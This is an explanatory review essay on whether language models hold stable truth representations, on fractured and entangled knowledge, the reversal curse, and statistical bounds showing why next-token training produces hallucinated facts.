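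These changes may not be failures. A good argument about a moral dilemma should be able to change someone's mind, and few of these questions have a correct answer. For unsafe requests, the "belief" is a decision about whether to comply. Geng and colleagues say that they did not examine internal representations. Their results show that stated opinions are easy to change in models much larger than most of those in probing studies, but can't confirm that a truth direction changes in those models.

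### What would count as a belief?

There are at least three ways to interpret these shifts. The model may have beliefs but fail to hold on to them, it may be adapting correctly to a role, or it may never have had beliefs at all. Choosing between these requires some standard for what a belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

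- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, stays the same when a sentence is rephrased, and also works on combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can decode it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when choosing what to write. If researchers made a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, for example, it should stop recommending umbrellas in the rain.

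Without a preceding conversation, Gemma's refitted direction does well on accuracy and reasonably well on uniformity, because it separated true from false answers on topics outside its training set. But it fails on uniformity in the chakras conversation, because it flipped within that single conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein anticipated this kind of failure. They say that if a model stores truth along one dimension but the direction flips with the subject, researchers would need a different decoding method for each subject.

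Herrmann and Levinstein, however, describe uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the tools available. If the role-play interpretation is right, a probe that accounted for the model's current role might work across subjects again. The failure would then come from the simple probe, and the model could still have a belief-like representation.

Coherence is harder to judge. If Gemma switched to representing every claim about chakras as true and every denial as false, those representations could still be consistent with one another. They are more likely to conflict with general science, which Gemma continued to represent normally. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma represented a claim about chakras as true at the same time as a scientific fact that contradicts it.

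The evidence on whether models use these representations is also mixed. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments are fairly good evidence that Llama 2 uses a truth direction when it judges a bare statement, but nobody seems to have repeated them while the model plays a role. Geng and colleagues found that debate changed Claude 4 Sonnet's actions in 40.0% of cases and its stated positions in 24.9%. If one belief had guided both, we might expect them to change together more closely, although safety training could also affect them differently.

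None of the four criteria covers how a belief should change over time. On the standard Bayesian view, a person who learns some evidence E should move from their old probability for a claim A to

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

which is the probability they previously gave to A on the assumption that E was true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require anything like this of a language model. If we did, Gemma's swings during the argument about consciousness would look irrational, because being assigned the other side of a debate isn't evidence for that side. But if the direction represents what the current speaker holds to be true, the same swings are exactly what it should do.

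This is the main reason to prefer the role-play interpretation of Lampinen and colleagues' results. That interpretation also explains why general facts survived and why the effect was stronger in larger models, whose representations would normally be expected to be more stable. Dies and colleagues' results look more like a failure to retain facts, at least until someone separates the "false" answers from the "neither" answers.

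### Do models represent propositions at all?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but people track the truth in many areas because it helps. A model could likewise track truth because it helps with prediction, which is what Ravfogel and colleagues found in their toy language.

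In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Mácha argues that language models hallucinate because truth can't constrain what they write. Only propositions, the claims that whole sentences express, can be true or false, and individual words can't. According to Mácha, models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no dedicated place to store a proposition together with its truth value.

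Mácha calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that neither training data nor users reliably indicate which sentences are true. A model trained only on true sentences would still have the truth representation problem, since it could recombine them into a false sentence.

The preprint's main empirical evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in models. In one cited example, researchers corrected a model that had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the model then became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If each fact had its own place in the model, correcting one shouldn't affect an unrelated one. Mácha proposes giving each basic proposition its own vector, independent of all the others, but acknowledges that this would take far more vectors than the roughly 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary.

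The editing results are good evidence that models store facts in an entangled way, but entangled facts can still be represented. Mácha accepts that models represent basic propositions, spread over many vectors, and cites studies that found directions associated with truth. This position is much weaker than the claim in the preprint's abstract that models lack an internal representation of propositions. The abstract's claim also conflicts with Marks and Tegmark's steering results.

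Part of the preprint's argument depends on the mistaken claim that a model's middle layers, where the philosopher David Chalmers thinks propositions may be represented, take shape during post-training. Next-token prediction already trains every layer, and researchers have found truth directions in base models such as Pythia and OLMo-3.

Mácha also appeals to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, the idea that we can attribute beliefs to someone only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. Mácha argues that language models hallucinate too often for this assumption to hold. Chalmers replies that people are often wrong too. A better reply may be that whether the assumption holds depends on the questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an interpreter should start with obvious matters. On those, Gemma was right 99% of the time with no prior conversation and 95% of the time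 after a long conversation about chakras. Charity is less justified on obscure subjects, where models hallucinate more.

The inversions support a narrower version of Mácha's view. Gemma doesn't seem to give a claim about chakras one truth value that holds regardless of who is speaking, or at least no probe has found one. But the two answers to each question stayed separate and swapped positions, which would be hard to explain if the model couldn't represent a claim as true or false.

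## Why might training leave knowledge fragmented?

In the example Mácha cites, editing a model to correct its answer about Namibia made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Mácha attributes this to how language models represent meaning. Another possibility is that training stores knowledge in a needlessly messy way, and that a different kind of training would keep unrelated facts apart. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis.

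A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another, as those for Namibia and Russia seem to in the editing example. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, which stores each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate the ideal with the function y = |x|. A unified network has a single weight, k, for the slope on both sides of zero:

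y = k [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

A fractured network might have two:

y = a max(0, x) + b max(0, −x)

If k, a and b are all 1, the two networks give the same output for every x. Suppose further training on positive numbers raises the slope to 1.1. The unified network's slope then rises for negative numbers too, while the fractured network changes only a and leaves b at 1. A language model that stored a fact separately for two wordings could likewise learn a correction for one wording and keep its old answer for the other.

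### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Kumar and colleagues could draw what each neuron computed across the whole picture, which nobody can do for a language model.

Kumar and colleagues started with a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew those pictures to produce the next generation. The researchers converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered one that performed the same computation. They then made a copy with random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that also trains language models.

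The two networks produced skulls that looked identical, but they represented them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network trained by gradient descent didn't seem to represent the two sides as symmetric in any of the 12 layers before its output.

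Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the other network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The disorder remained when they changed many weights together and when they looked at combinations of neurons, in case the real features were combinations rather than individual neurons.

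"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" suggests that the order of learning is a large part of the explanation. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, so later pictures inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent instead trained a network directly on the finished picture. The use of evolution probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because earlier researchers who used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets got more bloated networks than the originals. By analogy, a language model that encounters arithmetic and calculus at the same time might learn a separate version of arithmetic for use in calculus.

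The analogy is limited because a network that only draws one skull gains nothing from representing its symmetry once, as it has no new pixels to predict. A language model has to predict text it hasn't seen, so it benefits more from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might develop a unified representation, but they did not test this.

### Are language models fractured too?

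Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes mostly from outputs. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but it got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They call this clear evidence that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for different objects. That claim is too strong, because a single mechanism that is sensitive to irrelevant words could make the same mistake. GPT-4 no longer made it, but that doesn't show whether its mechanism was unified or just better trained.

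In another example, from April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to replace every other word in a sentence. When it changed "I" to "We", it also changed "am" to "are", although the prompt had told it to leave that word alone. This is a small case of fluency overriding an instruction. It is weaker evidence of fracture, because only the sentence task can produce ungrammatical output.

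Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules. One rule applied only if a piece had just been played on A4 and there were already pieces on B4 and C4. They also cite a finding that Claude added 36 and 59 partly through a rule about numbers near 40 and 50. But a model can combine several partial rules without being fractured, provided it uses the same rules wherever the sum appears.

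In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) review some evidence for and against fragmented representations. Several groups have found orderly geometric structures in language models' hidden states for counting, colours and days of the week. But Dong and colleagues reported that changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning reduced GPT-5's instruction-following performance by 18.3%. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that representations may be unified for subjects with plenty of training text and fractured for the rest. This is plausible, but Haller and colleagues found no support for it when they compared exam topics, although question length confounded their comparison.

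The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from small transformers trained to predict the next token. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent hidden processes. At each step, they combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token's form showed that it had five parts. Each process had three dimensions, two of which could vary independently. A model would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track the processes separately.

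The trained model used about 11 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its hidden states, and it represented the five processes in nearly separate subspaces. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions did much the same. Shai and colleagues then randomly replaced some of the tokens, so tracking the processes separately lost useful information. The models still began with about 10 dimensions and expanded later only if there was enough noise.

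So gradient descent can produce a factored representation, and transformers seem to prefer one. But the experiment hardly tests whether the representation is unified, because each process always appeared in the same form. A fact, by contrast, can appear in thousands of different sentences, and the model has to learn that they all express the same fact. A preference for factored representations could also cause some inconsistency if it leads a model to treat related facts as independent.

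### Attempts to repair the representations

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to use gradient descent to train tidier networks for drawing pictures. They repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated another in the same layer, then retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and many of the remaining neurons had symmetric patterns. Three other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so which connections remained mattered more than how many. The best number of layers also differed for each picture.

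Do and colleagues measured success by the share of weights they could alter slightly without a vision model failing to recognise the object. This is a questionable measure of how well organised a model is, because it also counts weights that do nothing. They left out transformers because it is unclear what a well-organised solution would look like in one.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether unified representations have practical benefits. They repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a pattern, such as the positive half of y = |x|, and then to restore it. Unified networks preserved the rest of the pattern substantially better than ordinary ones. However, they lost this advantage if the new version was incompatible with their structure or differed too much from the original. Most of these unified networks were built by hand or taken from Picbreeder, so the result doesn't show how to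 train one from scratch.

Sheppard and colleagues offer a more general method. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. The organizer is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Its input is the main network's activations, and the main network is trained to minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

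Here λ sets the weight of the second term. The main network therefore has to do its task with activations that are easy to compress. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activations first, so the main network can't reduce the error just by making them smaller. They also update the organizer using only the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise the organizer might learn to reconstruct the irregular ones too, which would remove the pressure on the main network to change them.

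Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neurons than ordinary ones, though the results varied between runs. For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. Such a model typically learns the training problems quickly but takes far longer to solve the others, a delay known as grokking. With only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. The table gives the median with an organizer added to weight decay.

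| What the organizer compressed | Trained organizer | Random organizer, never trained |
|---|---|---|
| One attention link across many problems | 8,000 | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 33,000 |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 41,000 |
| One neuron across many problems | 48,000 | 92,000 |

The best version was about 12 times faster, measured in steps of the main network, though each step takes more compute because there are two networks to run. In two of the four versions, a random organizer provided much of the benefit, so a good part of the gain may come from forcing the activations to be compressible, whether or not the organizer has learned anything about good representations. Without weight decay, the best version was 114 times faster than an unregularised model, but two of its eight runs never succeeded.

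The method hasn't yet been applied to a large language model. The current version assumes that each position in a sequence always has the same role, which is true of "x / y =" but not of ordinary text. Sheppard and colleagues also didn't test whether the more regular representations were more stable when the input was reworded.

### Facts that only work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then complete sentences that began with Hawthorne's name, but they couldn't say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

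The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored the fact. Predicting "*Abyssal Melodies*" after "Uriah Hawthorne" teaches a model to retrieve the title from the composer's name, but does not require it to retrieve the name from the title.

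Later training methods weakened the effect. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. LLaDA, a 2025 language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, was better than GPT-4o at recalling the preceding line of a poem, though worse at recalling the next one. All these models learned by gradient descent, so it can't be the whole cause. Left-to-right prediction and the order of words in the data evidently matter a great deal.

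### Why restatements matter

In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found that wording has a similar effect. They invented 100,000 people and trained a small model on their biographies. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When each person had one biography, the model could recite the text but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, it answered about 97% correctly.

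Allen-Zhu and Li also used a linear probe on the models' hidden states. When the training text included varied biographies of each person, the probe could read facts such as a birthplace from the hidden state at the person's name. With only one biography per person, the probe could read much of that information only after the model had seen other parts of the text, so a question that gave just the name was not enough to retrieve the answer. This is better evidence of fragmented knowledge in language models than the skull example, because they changed the training text and saw the representation change with it.

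It also suggests an ordinary explanation for some of the unstable answers. If most texts state an obscure fact in the same way, the model may tie the fact to that wording and fail to retrieve it when the wording changes. More varied text should help. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including many biographies of some "celebrities" even improved what the model learned about everyone else, as Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) note in *How do language models learn facts?*

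### When facts and false confidence appear

Zucchet and colleagues adapted these biographies to track learning as it happens. They gave each invented person six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and generated a new biography each time that person came up. They tested the model, which had about 44 million parameters, on sentence patterns it had never seen used for the person in question, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

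The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible from those statistics without knowing anything about any individual. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. Doubling the number of people roughly doubled the plateau's length.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model with its attention patterns replaced by those from a model that had finished the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Until attention links the attribute to the name, errors in predicting the attribute do little to correct what the model stores about that person.

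The order of the training data therefore matters. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then learned about the rare people slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided most of this trade-off, and the model ended up knowing more. This is one of the few clear cases where changing the order improved learning, as Kumar and colleagues' account of the skull would suggest. Zucchet and colleagues measured how much the model knew, but not whether its representations had become more unified.

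During the plateau, the model's predictions about people absent from its training data matched the general statistics, which is the best anyone could do without knowing the person. When the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. It was less confident in these predictions than in those about people it had learned about, so the difference could in principle be used to detect a guess. The model had probably learned to retrieve an answer for any name, whether or not it had stored one.

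When the finished model was trained on biographies of new people, within a few hundred steps it had lost much of what it had learned about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small network without attention behaved similarly, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where the facts are stored. This is entanglement in roughly Kumar and colleagues' sense, and it makes correcting a model's facts through further training risky.

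### Do larger models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. This is nearly the opposite of what might be expected if training tends to produce fragmented representations, since different models could then be fragmented in different ways. Kumar and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the optimism they question.

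Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items each one represents as similar. For every item, they found its k nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculated

alignment = average of (neighbours in common / k)

If two models share three of their 10 nearest neighbours for a typical item, their alignment is 0.3. Using images and their captions, researchers found that better language models were more closely aligned with vision models, even though the language models had been trained only on text. But the highest score was about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this meant weak alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise.

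In a later, more impressive test, Jha and colleagues learned to translate one model's representations of texts into another's without any examples of the same text in both (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's actual representations. This would be very hard if the two models organised texts in unrelated ways. The models were designed to represent whole texts for search and comparison, so the result may not apply to how a chatbot stores individual facts.

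Models can converge on similar representations even if the representations inside each model are unstable. Suppose two models both store a fact separately for two wordings, and both represent those wordings far apart. The two models' representations could be perfectly aligned, but a correction learned in one wording would still not reach the other in either model. Models trained on much the same text could easily share such gaps, since the same facts will be rare, or always worded the same way, in all of their training data.

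Bürger and colleagues found, for example, that Llama, Gemma and Mistral models all have a general truth direction and a second one that reverses when a statement is negated. Because of this shared structure, a probe trained only on affirmative statements is unreliable in all of them.

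## Why does next-word prediction produce fluent falsehoods?

Fragmented storage can explain why a model fails to retrieve a fact that was in its training text, but not why it then names a particular wrong city instead of leaving the question open. That behaviour depends on what next-token prediction rewards.

### What the loss rewards

Pre-training adjusts a base model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

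L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

Here p is the distribution of text that the corpus comes from, p̂ is the model's own distribution, and x is a text drawn from p. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is the same loss as the one for predicting each next token. It splits into two parts:

L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

H(p) is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is zero only if the two match. Neither term depends on whether x is true.

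Suppose a model has learned that biographies name a birthplace, but for one person 100 cities are equally likely. Its average loss is lowest when it gives each city a probability of 1%, which yields log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If it puts half its probability on one city and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the average loss rises to 7.56 bits. Hedging also raises the loss if the biographies in the corpus always name a city. Putting 10% on "an unknown town" then adds 0.15 bits.

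The model with the lowest loss therefore writes a grammatical sentence that is false 99% of the time. Greedy decoding makes the model pick the same city every time, but that city still has a 99% chance of being wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, three samples will all differ about 99% of the time. The answers can therefore vary without any shift in an internal representation, because the model may have no stored birthday to represent.

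Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting one token at a time isn't a statistical cause of these errors, because any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token predictions. They are responding to the explanation, sometimes given, that a model writing this way can start a sentence that has no true ending. They accept that predicting one token at a time may matter for transformers, which have limited computation for each token. It makes no difference in the birthplace example, because a model that chose the whole sentence at once would have no more information about the city.

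### Why grammar is easier than birthdays

Every biography in a corpus helps a model learn that a place name follows "was born in", but only texts about a particular person help it learn where that person was born. The corpus may contain only one such text, or none. A model can therefore learn the form of a sentence from millions of examples while having almost no evidence for its content.

Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, because no rule determines them. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well. But if a model composes new sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, however plausible each word is. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, and apply it to numbers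 that weren't in its training data.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a poor model rather than a missing fact. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

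### Calibration and facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala turned the argument about arbitrary facts into a lower bound on how often a model must hallucinate. The bound depends on calibration. In their example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

Calibration in a language model can be defined over pieces of information instead of tokens. A model is calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it generates with a probability of about z also have an average probability of z in the text it learned from. This requirement is weak because a model can meet it by giving every possible statement the same probability, just as a forecaster can be calibrated by always giving the annual average chance of rain.

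The bound also needs an estimate of how many facts the training data left out. I. J. Good published one in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and it uses only the facts that appear exactly once:

MF = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / n

where n is the number of training documents, each stating at most one fact. Suppose ten documents state the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F. Three facts appear once, so the estimate is that 30% of further documents would state something new. To see why, remove one of the ten documents at random. There is a 30% chance that it contained a fact found in none of the others.

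If 30% of future documents will state new facts, a calibrated model has to give roughly 30% of its output to statements that weren't in its training data. It can't tell which of those statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that output is false. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

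Miscalibration is the distance between the model's distribution and a calibrated one. The third term is tiny when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and the last term is tiny for a large corpus.

The bound varies by type of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches state something found nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it writes about. Published articles are different because their titles also appear on CVs, in indexes and in other articles' references. The bound therefore doesn't explain invented references, which models were notorious for. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must produce them, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

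### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. In the judging task, half the test examples are real text and half are errors drawn uniformly at random.

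Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The bound is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
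- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration. If A is the set of statements that the model accepts, δ is the difference between A's share of the model's output and its share of real text.

The proof is short. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so err_iiv is the average of the model's error rates on them. Doubling it gives the share of real text that the model rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts:

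2 × err_iiv = p(not A) + |E ∩ A|/|E|

Each error in the accepted set A has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors make up at least |E ∩ A|/|E| of the model's output, which gives the second term. The first term comes from the output outside A, which is at least p(not A) − δ of the total. Valid statements there have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output outside A is wrong, and adding the two amounts of wrong output gives the bound.

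An example with birthdays shows how close the bound can be. Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 people equally often, and each text states one person's birthday. The model gives the correct birthday for 800 of them. The other 200 people get 20% of its output, which matches their share of the corpus, but this is spread evenly over all 365 dates for each person. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so |E| is 364,000. Each pairing of one of the 200 people with a date has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off.

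The model therefore rejects every statement about those 200 people, including the true ones. It misclassifies 20% of the true statements and none of the false ones, so err_iiv is 10%. The model is calibrated at this cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 20% − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### The singleton rate

In this example we knew how many birthdays the model lacked. For real training data, Kalai and colleagues estimate the share from singletons, questions that the data answers exactly once. If N is the number of training examples and sr is the number of singletons divided by N, then with a probability of at least 99%

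err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, this one covers questions as well as free text, and it holds even when the training data includes "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That leaves out the correction terms, which matter unless the dataset is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives:

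| Training examples N | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the formula is negative) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

They also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%, so in this setting the singleton rate nearly equals the error rate of the best calibrated model.

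The singletons are used to estimate how much the data left out altogether, so the bound would hold even if a model memorised all of them perfectly. The singleton rate is a share of examples rather than of people. If 200 people's birthdays appear once each and ten celebrities' appear 80 times each, the rate is 20%, although 95% of the people are singletons. The error rate applies when questions come up as often as they did in training, so users who mostly ask about obscure people should expect more errors.

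### Which assumptions matter?

The assumption of error-free training data favours the model, since real data contains errors that it can copy. The bounds depend much more on the assumption that facts are arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true. In the later bound, the answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. Real facts are rarely so arbitrary. A surname can be a clue to a birthplace, and a person's lunch is easy to predict if they eat the same thing every day. A model that learns such patterns can make fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

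The bound is also useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so subtracting |V|/|E| leaves no useful lower bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

Calibration is the other main assumption, and they argue that it follows from the loss. Suppose the statements that a model accepts make up 80% of real text but only 70% of its output. If we multiply the probabilities of those statements by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is

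dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A) = −0.1

Raising s slightly would therefore reduce the loss, so training has not finished. The size of the loss's slope with respect to s is δ, which should be small in any well-trained model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

The evidence from real models is less direct. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But OpenAI used multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala note that this measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem. The kind in their theorem may be impossible to measure in ordinary text, because there are so many ways to state a fact.

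In the preprint *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) argue that calibration isn't essential to Kalai and Vempala's result. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's other assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, and a model that hallucinates must be innovating. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken in this way.

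This result is narrower than the word "innovation" suggests, because it covers only the invention of arbitrary facts. The framework treats a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and it assumes that nothing in the data helps to identify which unseen statements are facts. This excludes systematic facts, such as a correct sum that was in no training document but that a model can write because it has learned to add. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model risks error whenever it says something new. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves in a more abstract setting that some collections of languages force any program that learns only from examples to keep making errors at a certain rate.

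### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships on small models. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. They varied how often facts repeated in the 10,000 training examples. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

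This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration rose too and the bound subtracts it. But a bigram model also makes errors for another reason. It predicts a film's year from the genre alone, so it easily combines parts of different films. Miao and Kearns report that models that used more context hallucinated less, though the overall relationship was the same.

They then fine-tuned four older transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. They repeated a small part of the training data to make the models less calibrated, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and so a less calibrated model can in principle hallucinate less. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, the smallest T5 hallucinated about 40% less. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while the accuracy of a model trained without the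 repetition kept improving slowly.

In both GPT-2 models, which write from left to right as chatbots do, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. These results are consistent with the bound, which only sets a minimum, but they show that miscalibration alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate. A model can also reduce its hallucination rate in free text just by writing about the repeated people more often, a risk that Miao and Kearns acknowledge.

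They treated the bound as a guide and didn't check the inequality itself. The reviewers' initials and affiliations also match those of Kalai and Vempala, so this isn't entirely independent confirmation. Nobody seems to have tested the bound on a large model with its real pre-training data, which would require counting how often each fact appears, however it is worded.

### Why not just say "I don't know"?

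A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. Neither contradicts the bound, because both are badly miscalibrated. Their output is distributed very differently from human text, so their loss would be very high.

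In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more examples of "I don't know" to the corpus wouldn't remove most of a base model's hallucinations, even if the corpus were also free of errors. This is because people's admissions of ignorance reflect what they don't know, rather than what the model doesn't know. An obituary writer knows the birthday of the person who died and states it. A model that imitates obituaries will state a birthday just as often, whether or not it has seen the right one. To abstain when it doesn't know the date, the model would have to go by its own knowledge, and the training loss doesn't reward doing so.

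The bound therefore applies to base models, despite the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper. They caution that the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can trade calibration for fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Explaining why assistants still guess then requires looking at post-training, including whether developers' tests reward guessing.

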